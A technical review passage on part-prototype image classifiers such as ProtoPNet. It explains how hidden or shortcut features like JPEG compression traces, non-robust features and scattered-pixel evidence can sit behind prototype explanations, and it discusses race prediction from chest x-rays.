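# Uninterpretable and shortcut features in part-prototype models

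## How part-prototype models work and where a hidden feature can enter

Part-prototype models are image classifiers that compare parts of an image with learned prototypes and add up the similarity scores for each class. A prototype is a vector that represents one part of an image, such as the head of a certain woodpecker, and is usually shown as a patch cut from a training photograph. A prediction can then be justified with pairs of pictures, each showing a part of the new image and the training patch it is said to resemble.

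Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the first such model, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), in *This Looks Like That*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019. Many variants followed, and Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, found 53 papers on part-prototype models in leading venues between 2019 and 2025, most of them about images. These models all show the human reader pictures but compute with vectors from an ordinary neural network, and a vector can encode things that nobody can see in its picture.

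### From a photograph to a class score

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The model begins with a backbone, an ordinary neural network that turns an image into a grid of vectors before the model compares them with prototypes. For the backbone, they took standard image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, and added two small layers. From a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the backbone computes a 7 by 7 grid with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. Each of the 49 vectors roughly represents the part of the photograph at its position, and "patch" means both the vector and that part of the photograph.

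Every class has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for the birds. A prototype has as many numbers as a patch vector, so the model can subtract one from the other, square the differences and add them up. The result is the squared distance d². A formula then turns distance into similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score from overflowing when the distance is zero, as *This Looks Like Those* (2023) explains. The score is high when the patch vector is very close to the prototype and drops towards zero as they move apart, quickly at first and then more slowly.

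For one prototype and one image, this gives 49 scores, one per position, which form the activation map. The model keeps only the largest score, so a prototype counts as present if it matches well anywhere in the image. To score each class, the model multiplies each prototype's largest score by its weight for that class and adds up the products.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a test bird matches a head prototype of the red-bellied woodpecker with a similarity of 6.499. Multiplying this by the class weight of 1.180 gives 7.669 points. A wing prototype adds 4.950 points and another prototype 4.310. With the remaining prototypes, the red-bellied woodpecker reaches 32.736 points, against 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker, and the model classifies the bird correctly. Across six backbones, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network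 without prototypes, and with two backbones it was higher.

### What training rewards

Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, while the class weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. This stage minimises the sum of three terms. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, penalises wrong predictions. The cluster loss is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of that image's class, averaged over all training images. Lowering it pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the right class. The separation loss is the same average computed with the prototypes of all the wrong classes and given a minus sign, so lowering it pushes patches away from those prototypes.

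Chen and colleagues chose this design because it should make prototypes drift towards features characteristic of their class. If a prototype of one species encoded something that other species also have, images of those species would activate it, and both the separation loss and the cross-entropy would rise. But the model learns from image-level labels alone, with no heads or wings marked, and none of the three loss terms depends on whether a person can see the feature. Suppose every photograph of one species came from a camera that leaves a faint regular pattern. A prototype that encoded the pattern would do well on both the cluster loss and the separation loss, just as a prototype for a distinctive beak would.

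The next step is projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its own class. Until then, a prototype is a learned vector with no corresponding image patch; projection gives it one that the model can display. A last round of training adjusts only the class weights, pushing those that connect a prototype to other classes towards zero. This makes the model rely less on reasoning such as "this is species A because it lacks the marks of species B".

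Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, moving the 2,000 prototypes does not spoil the predictions if each prototype moves only a little. Their theorem bounds the change in a class score by m′ · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far each prototype may move. With ten prototypes per class, the bound is between about 6.9 and 8.1 points for any δ. The prediction stays the same if the leading class is ahead by twice the bound, or about 14 to 16 points, which is a large lead (the woodpecker above had just under 16). The theorem covers only the predicted label, not whether the displayed patch looks, to a person, like what the vector encodes.

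To draw a prototype's picture, the software runs the training image through the model and enlarges the 7 by 7 activation map to the size of the photograph. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) identifies the method as cubic interpolation, which draws smooth curves between the known values. The prototype's picture is the smallest rectangle around all pixels in the top 5 per cent of the enlarged map. The software processes a test image in the same way and lays the map over it in colour. The enlarged map has about 50,000 pixels but is computed from only 49 values, so its fine contours come from the interpolation.

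### Two later designs

PIP-Net (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) uses each of the backbone's output channels as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors. At every grid position, a softmax turns the channels' values into shares that sum to 1, so a larger share for one channel leaves less for the others. A channel's presence score is its highest share anywhere in the image. The class weights are never negative and mostly zero, so only a few prototypes add to each class's score. Before it learns any labels, PIP-Net trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. The designers chose alterations after which a person would still call the two copies similar, which brings some human judgement into the training.

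ProtoViT replaces the convolutional backbone with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square tokens and relates them to one another. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*. Each prototype consists of several sub-prototypes, which the model matches one at a time to neighbouring tokens, always taking the closest remaining pair. It can also switch off sub-prototypes it does not need. A prototype can therefore follow the shape of a wing, whereas ProtoPNet would mark a rectangular region. ProtoViT keeps the projection step but measures closeness by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. The choice of measure is still unsettled. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues report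 that an angular measure makes even the original ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its training settings. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) aims to cover the different measures in one framework.

### Why the designers expected prototypes to expose shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended use. Some papers call it a confounder or a Clever Hans artefact, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces. An ordinary classifier outputs only a label, so its reliance on a shortcut can go unnoticed for years. Post-hoc methods, which explain a trained model from outside, give an approximation that may miss what the model does.

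The case for prototypes was strong. Chen and colleagues stressed that the explanation is part of the computation, because the similarity scores shown to the reader are the numbers the model adds up. According to Elhadri and colleagues, researchers call ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because its last layer is a simple linear sum, its decision depends on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. If all of this holds, an auditor can check the prototypes one by one for features the model should not use, before it is used on new images. Ma and colleagues add that projection makes this audit possible. Without it, they argue, a prototype is an arbitrary vector, and even its nearest training patch may be arbitrarily far away.

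Such audits have caught unwanted prototypes. Chen and colleagues found some prototypes that stood for background, and the training patches nearest to them usually came from a mixture of classes. They used this pattern to remove such prototypes automatically. In a more recent example, *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) ranks a model's prototypes by how often each one dominates a decision. The last three in the ranking show the habitat, which a reader can easily recognize as the wrong basis for telling male gazelles from females.

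The pruning rule catches background that many classes share, but it misses background that occurs with only one class, because a prototype of that background has neighbours only from that class. This is the kind of background that creates a shortcut. Background was also less likely to influence the bird experiments than most applications, because the main models were trained on photographs cropped to the bird. The examples therefore support only a more limited expectation, that someone who looks at the prototypes has a fair chance of finding a shortcut if it is visible, sits in one place and has its own prototype.

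### A prototype with two ingredients

Now take a shortcut that shares its prototype with something respectable. Imagine a latent space with only two coordinates, where the first encodes "head shape" and the second encodes "compression trace", the faint blocky residue that JPEG compression leaves in an image file. The prototype is (1, 1), because the training patch behind it shows a head and comes from a compressed file. With ε = 0.0001 the formula gives these scores:

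| Patch in the new image | Vector | d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, with trace | (1, 0.9) | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Same head, without trace | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.69 |
| Trace, without head | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.69 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 2 | 0.41 |

A person would see the same head in the patches in the top two rows, but the model scores one as an excellent match and the other as hardly better than a patch that has nothing in common with the prototype. With a class weight of 1, removing the trace lowers the class score by almost four points. The picture of the prototype shows only a head, so a reader who sees it beside the compressed test image, with a score of 4.61, would reasonably conclude that the model recognised the head.

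The steep start of the logarithmic formula exaggerates the effect, but another measure would not remove it. With cosine similarity, the head with the trace scores 0.999 and the clean head 0.71. The toy example is unrealistic mainly because its coordinates are so easy to interpret. A real prototype has at least 128 unnamed coordinates, and a single property can be spread over many of them. The situation itself is plausible. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) deliberately created it in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by compressing the training images of half the bird species.

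Projection does not prevent this. It ties the prototype to a real patch, as intended, but that patch contains both a head and a trace, and the patch's vector encodes both.

### The semantic gap

Hoffmann and colleagues gave the general problem its usual name, the semantic gap, which is the difference between what is close in latent space and what looks similar to a person. They argued that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the model treats two patches as similar if and only if a human does. They reasoned that a person reading an explanation looks at two pictures and has to work out why they match, which succeeds only if the model rates them as similar for the same reasons she does. Otherwise, she would have to understand the latent vectors themselves, which come from the opaque network that the prototypes were meant to make readable.

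The equivalence can fail in either direction. In the table above, two patches look alike to a person, but the model scores them far apart. Patches that look nothing alike can also end up close together in latent space. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task in which children in a drawing are happy if there is a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A person would want one prototype for the sun and another for the dog, but a model trained only to pull images of the same class together can use a single prototype for both. The sun and the dog are both visible, so a semantic gap can arise without an invisible feature. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the main cause is that training shapes the latent space only by class, not by appearance.

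The condition that Hoffmann and colleagues state is in one respect weaker than the argument behind it. It requires only that the model and a person reach the same verdicts, while the argument requires that they do so for the same reasons. If every photograph of a species in the training and test sets carries the compression trace, the model and a person can agree on every pair of patches and still have different reasons. Agreement on ordinary test images is therefore little evidence of what a prototype encodes. Testing that requires separating the head from the trace and checking the score again.

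### Invisible is one thing, illegitimate another

Discussions of hidden features often conflate whether people can perceive a feature with whether it is a shortcut. An uninterpretable feature is a pattern that affects the model's output but people cannot perceive, or cannot recognise as meaningful, in the image or the explanation. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task and on where the model will be used.

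Shortcuts have two standard definitions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut feature by its behaviour. Such a feature helps on test images drawn from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ from them systematically. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they swapped places.

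*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead starts from someone's decision about which features are relevant to the task. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, and a shortcut arises when the model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the task. Water in the background is a shortcut if the task is to recognise waterbirds by their anatomy, but it is relevant evidence if the task is to sort birds by the habitat in the picture.

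A sticker on a road sign is a visible shortcut if it happens to go with one label in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues recount another visible shortcut, a metal token in X-rays that a pneumonia classifier used to identify the hospital. A compression trace that marks one class is also a shortcut, but a nearly invisible one. People tend to forget that a feature can also be uninterpretable and validly predictive. For example, a pattern that no radiologist can make out in a scan might track the disease itself, in every hospital and on every machine. Geirhos and colleagues allow for this when they note that agreement with human decision rules is not always the aim, since in medicine one may want to do better than people.

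The two properties also need different tests. Testing whether people can perceive a feature requires experiments with people, while testing whether it is a shortcut requires data in which the feature and the label no longer occur together. The definition by intention is of little practical help for an invisible pattern, because nobody can list a feature as relevant before knowing what it is. Such a pattern has to be tested using the definition by behaviour, which requires images from another source.

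### Where a feature can escape notice

A hidden feature can enter a part-prototype model's explanation in three places: the prototype vector, the map that locates the match, and the reader's interpretation.

The vector encodes the head and the trace together. The similarity score is a single number computed from all the coordinates, and ProtoPNet's output doesn't separate the contribution of the shape from that of the trace left by the file format. Elhadri and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, noting that a match does not show whether the model responded to shape, colour or texture.

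The map shows only where the prototype matches the image, and even that location can be wrong, since the highlighted region need not contain the pixels that produced the score. A correct map can also mislead. A compression trace covers the whole photograph, so a prototype that needs both the head and the trace will peak on the head, and the trace will not stand out on the map.

Prototype images don't show which feature the model matched, so viewers have to guess. Shown two bird heads side by side, most people will assume that the model matched the shape of the head, because that is the feature they would use themselves. The rectangular patches make such guesses easier because they usually contain several things at once. Elhadri and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, citing a ProtoPNet that classified neighbourhoods by housing prices and whose prototypes were so large that each included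 several elements of the scene. Two people can focus on different elements of such a patch and both think they understand the model.

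## Ordinary image classifiers that use patterns people cannot recognise

A prototype can encode only what the backbone computes. Chen and colleagues took ProtoPNet's backbones from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, convolutional networks that usually serve as ordinary classifiers. Researchers have found that such networks, without prototypes, can classify images by patterns that people cannot see or cannot make sense of. Like these classifiers, ProtoPNet is trained with a cross-entropy loss, so in principle it could have the same problem. Only experiments on prototype models can show whether such patterns end up in prototypes.

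### Robust and non-robust features

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people don't notice the change, but a classifier mislabels it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the classifier is responding to real patterns in the image collection. They argued that these patterns predict the label well, even on new images, but that a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Many researchers had instead seen the errors as a malfunction caused by the huge number of possible images or by statistical flukes in the training data.

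Their definitions are for a task with two classes, whose labels y are +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. A feature is useful if its values tend to agree with the labels, where E stands for the average over all images:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is also robust if the agreement survives the worst perturbation δ from a permitted set, such as all changes too small to notice:

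E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with γ = 0. Suppose one feature measures beak length and has a usefulness of 0.6, and no permitted perturbation can shift it by more than 0.1. Its usefulness is at least 0.5 in the worst case, so it is robust. Another feature measures a faint texture and has a usefulness of 0.4, but a permitted perturbation can always shift it by 0.9. Its usefulness falls to −0.5 in the worst case, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

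Ordinary training rewards both features, since the loss depends only on how well they predict the label. The definitions don't mention human perception, but they are indirectly connected to it. If a change that nobody can see reverses a feature, people cannot be using that feature to recognise the object.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They began with an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, say a dog, they chose a target class, say cat, and computed a small perturbation that made the classifier output "cat". They labelled the perturbed image "cat", although a person would still see a dog. Then they trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on the unperturbed test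 photographs with their correct labels.

They made one version of the training set with random target classes and another with a fixed rule that, for example, gave every dog image the target class "cat". They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
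| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, what a person sees in a training image is unrelated to its label, so the new classifier has almost nothing to learn from except the perturbation. It still classifies most of the unperturbed test photographs correctly. Whatever the perturbation added to the "cat" images must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. If the perturbation had only exploited a quirk of the first network, the new classifier would have learned that quirk and done no better on the CIFAR-10 test set than the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

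The fixed rule gives lower accuracy but stronger evidence. A classifier trained on this set could learn that dog shapes mean "cat", and would then get every real dog wrong. It scored 43.7 per cent even though the visible content pointed to the wrong answer. The fixed rule also helps with a known weakness of the random version. Ilyas and colleagues cite a calculation by Gabriel Goh, who found that the perturbations also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class, and that a classifier can get a small amount of accuracy from this leakage alone. Under the fixed rule, the leakage would have to outweigh the much stronger visible features of the original class.

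The experiment shows that adversarial examples can come from real patterns in the data, but not that all of them do. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier could not learn anything that worked on normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of network weights, and separates them from samples that use non-robust features. A successful noise attack on a bird prototype therefore does not by itself show that the attack used a pattern the prototype learned from the data.

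Ilyas and colleagues also argued that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, nobody can expect an explanation that both makes sense to people and is faithful to the model, which is what prototype models were meant to provide.

### Are the features real?

A pattern can predict a label and still tell us little about the image. If an attacker adds the same meaningless pattern (a "backdoor") to every training image of one class, a classifier can learn to recognise the class by that pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues suspected that non-robust features resemble such backdoors (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, 2023). They reasoned that a genuinely useful feature should also help with other kinds of learning, and Ilyas and colleagues had tested only training with class labels.

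They used a different kind of training set, also from the 2019 paper. To make a non-robust version of an image, they took another image and adjusted it slightly until an ordinary network's internal activations resembled those for the original image. The result still looks mostly like the image they started from. Robust versions came from the same procedure, but with a network that had been trained on images perturbed to fool it (adversarial training).

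Li and colleagues then trained networks in four ways: with class labels, by contrastive learning (matching altered copies of the same image), by filling in hidden parts of images, and by removing added noise, as diffusion models do. They measured how accurately a linear classifier could recognise the classes from each network's output, then divided this by the accuracy for a network trained the same way on normal images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio for the non-robust images was 0.645 when the network learned from labels and 0.141 when it learned to remove noise. For the robust images, the ratios were 0.880 and 0.861. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.307 for the non-robust images and 0.791 for the robust ones.

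Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks with the same architecture trained in different ways. The paper also questions whether the features classed as robust are in fact robust. A classifier trained on robust images was 81.79 per cent accurate on normal test images, but only 12.37 per cent accurate under a stronger attack than the one Ilyas and colleagues had used.

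None of this overturns the relabelling experiment, which Li and colleagues did not repeat. The disagreement is largely about what counts as a real feature, and it does little to reduce the concern about prototype models. ProtoPNet learns from class labels, the setting in which non-robust features work well. PIP-Net's first training stage resembles contrastive learning, so it might rely less on these particular features. But networks trained without labels also have non-robust features. When Li and colleagues extracted such features from a contrastive network on CIFAR-10, training on the resulting images gave an accuracy of 60.02 per cent with contrastive learning but only 18.71 per cent with labels. Changing the training method may therefore only replace one set of faint patterns with another.

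*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a prototype could combine such a feature with a visible body part, as in the toy example with the head and the compression trace.

### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) altered images only by removing pixels. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier treats parts of an image as strong evidence for a class even though people see nothing meaningful in them.

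Their method starts with the class the network predicts for the full image. It masks each pixel in turn, replacing it with the average value over all images, and checks how far the network's confidence in that class drops. The pixel whose masking lowers the confidence least stays masked, and the search repeats with the rest. The pixels masked last support the prediction most. The smallest group of them that still brings the confidence above a threshold, such as 99 per cent, is called a sufficient input subset. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so removing them one at a time takes more than 500,000 evaluations of the network. For the larger ImageNet images, the researchers used gradients to rank all the pixels at once and masked them in batches. This still guarantees that a subset is sufficient, but not that it is the smallest.

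On CIFAR-10, the average subset at 99 per cent confidence contained less than 5 per cent of an image's pixels, or about 50 coloured dots. When Carter and colleagues kept exactly 5 per cent of the pixels, a ResNet18 trained on full images classified 94.76 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 95.17 per cent when it had all the pixels. For VGG16, the figures were 93.27 and 93.69 per cent. The networks' confidence was slightly higher on the dots than on the full images.

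Four people tried the same task on 100 test images, seeing each image first with 5 per cent of its pixels, then with 30 and 50 per cent. At 5 per cent they chose the right class 19.2 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. In earlier research, people were roughly 94 per cent accurate on full CIFAR-10 images. The sample was small and the participants had no training images to practise on, but practice seems unlikely to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

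On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9.14 per cent of an image's pixels to reach 90 per cent confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the borders, outside the object. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they consisted of sky. People can easily understand bamboo as a shortcut once somebody points it out, but they cannot say what the scattered dots in the CIFAR-10 images depict, even when they know where the dots are.

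A network that can classify an image from a few pixels may still use others when it has the whole image. A mostly blank image is unlike anything in its training data, and its output may be partly an accident of its weights. One piece of evidence for this is that a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified only 25.8 per cent of the first network's pixel subsets correctly.

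To test whether the dots carry real information about the classes, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on them alone. A ResNet18 trained and tested on subsets containing 5 per cent of the pixels reached 94.96 per cent accuracy, and Inception v3 reached 71.4 per cent on ImageNet with 10 per cent of the pixels. They concluded that the subsets contain valid statistical patterns. This may not follow, because the first network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so the arrangement of the dots could reveal the class. Their control experiment avoids this problem by choosing 5 per cent of the pixels at random. A ResNet18 still reached 51.27 per cent, about five times the rate of guessing.

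Averaging several networks helped somewhat by making the sufficient subsets larger, and so did blanking out a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing. Blanking lowered ResNet18's accuracy by one percentage point on normal images but raised it from 75.08 to 80.35 per cent on corrupted ones. An adversarially trained network still overinterpreted its images, so protection against invisible perturbations does not guarantee that a model relies on patterns people recognise.

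For a prototype, this means that a rectangle with a bird's head in it may owe its score to a few scattered pixels inside.

### Race in medical images

Anyone can recognise a dog in a photograph, so the researchers above had to hide it before comparing people with networks. Medical images allow a different kind of test, because a network can learn to predict something that experts do not see in the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the paper treats as a social category, not a biological one.

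They measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest x-rays, a ResNet34 reached between 0.981 and 0.986 for Asian, Black and White patients. The same network reached between 0.947 and 0.962 on x-rays from another collection, CheXpert.

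It is less well established that people cannot recognise race in such images. Gichoya and colleagues say radiologists widely believe it is almost impossible, but they list no experiment in which radiologists tried.

The obvious explanations did not account for the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the diagnoses at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together 0.65. Limiting the brightness of the brightest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.960. However, a model trained on data in which the groups had the same distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits this conclusion less well.

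Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) filtered the images and trained new models on the results to test whether the information is in the broad shapes or the fine texture. They describe the method in *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study. A low-pass filter keeps slow changes of brightness across an image, which form the large structures, and a high-pass filter keeps rapid changes, which form edges and texture. In a map of these changes by frequency, the slow ones lie in the middle, and the diameter of a circle around them sets how much each filter keeps or removes.

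With the low-pass filter, performance stayed high until the diameter shrank to about ten, when the images also looked badly blurred. With the high-pass filter, performance stayed high up to a diameter of 100, although no anatomy was visible and the radiologists on the research team could not tell that the images were x-rays. So the models could use fine texture alone, but they did not depend on it, because they also performed well on blurred images.

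The information was also present in more than one part of the image. In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues divided each x-ray into nine squares and trained models to separate White patients from all others. Removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square from the top row, the AUC was 0.87 or 0.88, and with only the bottom middle square it was 0.60. An activation map would therefore reveal as little about such a feature as about a compression trace.

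### How the x-ray was taken

Networks may recognise race in chest x-rays partly from the settings staff use to take and process the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*, 2024) links race recognition to these settings and reports that correcting for them reduces the underdiagnosis of disadvantaged groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) also describes recording parameters such as view position as major contributors. View position is the direction from which the beam passes through the patient, and it often depends on whether the patient can stand. If view position differs between groups of patients in a hospital's records, a network can use it to predict the group.

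This would be what *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a sampling-induced correlation, one that comes from how people collected the data and not from the world. Gichoya and colleagues had considered this possibility. They pointed out that within MIMIC-CXR, and within CheXpert, all patients had their x-rays taken in the same places and by the same processes. Models trained on images from a single machine also did well. These checks make it unlikely that differences between hospitals or machines are the full explanation. However, a single machine can take images from different directions and with different settings, so the checks don't rule out the later explanation.

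Studies of heart images suggest that how well a classifier predicts race, and what it uses to do so, varies with the type of image. For ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports accurate predictions of age and sex, but weaker predictions of race that did not generalise well to another institution. It attributes the race predictions to known differences between the groups of patients. For magnetic resonance images, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports very high accuracy, and the strongest activations were in fat under the skin and in image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed the heart from the images, but was lower when they cropped the images tightly around it.

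### Encoding a feature and using it

Those networks learned to predict race because researchers trained them to. Banerjee and colleagues also trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease in chest x-rays, froze it, and replaced only its last layer with one that predicts race. The new layer predicted race with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.86, so the network's internal vectors contained information about race even though it had been trained to detect disease.

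Diagnostic networks may encode race without relying on it for their diagnoses. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that Ben Glocker and colleagues found that these networks encode race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet photographs, which suggests that they use it as a shortcut only slightly, if at all. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports similar results for recent encoders, with an AUC for race on CheXpert of 0.78 for RAD-DINO, which was made for chest x-rays, and 0.76 for the general-purpose DINOv2.

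Error rates differ between groups, but this alone does not establish the cause. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) compares 299 chest x-ray models and finds that AUC does not differ significantly by race in either of two hospital datasets. But when all patients share one threshold for a positive result, the false positive rate differs significantly by race in 259 of the models on MIMIC-CXR and in 140 on CheXpert.

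A prototype model may be more likely than an ordinary classifier to use the features it encodes. An ordinary classifier's last layer can give zero weight to information that does not help. ProtoPNet's distance formula weights all coordinates equally, so any information left in the patch vectors can change the similarity score. The small layers that Chen and colleagues added to the backbone could learn to filter out such information, but only if it does not help predict the label.

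## Compression traces and invisible noise in bird prototypes

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether details that people overlook can change ProtoPNet's similarity scores. They started from the condition that the model rates two patches as similar if and only if a person would. This condition rests on a definition of interpretability that requires a system to describe its decisions simply enough for a person to understand, in terms meaningful to that person. They added that the description must match the model's internal reasoning, since a clear but inaccurate description has no value.

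The condition has two parts, and one clear exception is enough to refute either. The first is that patches that look alike to a person also get a high similarity score, which Hoffmann and colleagues tested with JPEG compression. The second is that patches with a high score look alike to a person, which they tested with noise designed to mislead the model. For both tests they trained ProtoPNets on the 200 bird species of CUB-200-2011, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as backbones and otherwise the same training setup as Chen and colleagues.

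### Compressing half the species

Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed their photographs as JPEGs at 20 per cent quality, and left the other photographs unchanged. Similar differences in compression can arise by accident when a collection combines images from several sources, for example if one website compresses its pictures heavily and another does not.

In this training set, the compression trace shows which of two groups of 100 species a bird belongs to. A network that encodes the trace can rule out the other group, which lowers both the cross-entropy and the separation loss, but it still needs features of the bird itself to choose among the remaining 100. Training therefore rewards prototypes that combine a body part with the trace, like the prototype (1, 1) in the earlier toy example, and projection keeps the combination.

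They measured accuracy on two versions of the test photographs, one with photographs of the same 100 species compressed and one with no added compression. The table also includes ProtoPNets trained on the original photographs and others trained with random compression as a possible fix.

| Training photographs | Test photographs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 75.75% | 79.58% | 76.39% |
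| 100 species compressed | Same 100 species compressed | 80.19% | 82.14% | 81.08% |
| 100 species compressed | Original | 44.75% | 46.12% | 49.60% |
| Compressed at random | Same 100 species compressed | 74.70% | 76.58% | 74.59% |
| Compressed at random | Original | 76.32% | 77.70% | 76.30% |

When the test photographs carried the same compression traces, the models trained on the compressed species were 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary ProtoPNets. Choosing a model by its accuracy on these photographs would have meant picking one with the shortcut. On the original photographs, the models with the shortcut identified fewer than half of the birds correctly.

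The whole drop in accuracy comes from the compressed species, which had lost their trace. The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both test sets, so the model's answers for them are too. With ResNet-34, overall accuracy dropped by 36 points. If each group makes up half of the test photographs, accuracy on the compressed species dropped by about 72 points. Even if the model had recognised all of these birds with the trace, it would have recognised only about 28 per cent without it. If its accuracy on them had started at the overall average of 82 per cent, it would have fallen to about 10 per cent. The corresponding drops for the compressed species are about 71 points with ResNet-18 and 63 with VGG-19.

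A likely reason for such a collapse is that the models had also learned to use the absence of a trace as evidence. In training, every photograph without the trace showed one of the other 100 species. If a species' training photographs were compressed, the missing trace in an uncompressed photograph of it is therefore evidence for the wrong 100 species, and the model identifies the bird correctly only if other features outweigh that evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues don't report which species the models chose instead, which would have confirmed this explanation.

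### What happened to the explanations

To see the effect on a single explanation, Hoffmann and colleagues took a test photograph of a species whose photographs had been compressed, choosing one that the model classified correctly with the compression trace present. They found the prototype with the highest similarity score, then measured the same prototype's score on the original photograph. In the cases they show, the prototype matched a part of the bird in the compressed photograph that a person would also pick. Its score was much lower on the original photograph, which looks almost the same.

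They selected these cases because the effect was visible in them, and they give no average drop in similarity over the whole test set. The accuracy figures partly make up for the missing average. ProtoPNet computes its class scores only from the similarity scores, so if removing the trace changes the predicted species, it must have changed the similarity scores. An accuracy loss of 60 to 70 points on half of the species is too large to come from a few unusual photographs.

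Hoffmann and colleagues also checked whether removing the trace changed which prototypes scored highest. If it lowered every similarity score by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same and the explanation would include the same parts. For one photograph per backbone, they plotted the 75 highest-scoring prototypes on the compressed version alongside the same prototypes' scores on the original, then did the reverse. The top few prototypes generally did not stay at the top.

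Three photographs are a small sample, but the accuracy results again support the conclusion. Multiplying all the similarity scores by the same positive factor would not change the predicted species. The predictions changed for most of the affected birds, so the trace must have altered the relative importance of the prototypes.

The compression trace is harder to notice in an explanation than Hoffmann and colleagues suggest. They write that the gap is not severe for bird images, where people can easily detect a flaw in an explanation, and that it matters more in fields such as medical imaging. People can easily see the flaw when the model matches a bird's head to a stomach. But in the compression experiment, the explanation of a compressed photograph pairs similar-looking parts, as in the toy example, and the fault is visible only beside an uncompressed copy. A person would need to suspect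 compression already to make that comparison.

### A shortcut or just a fragile network?

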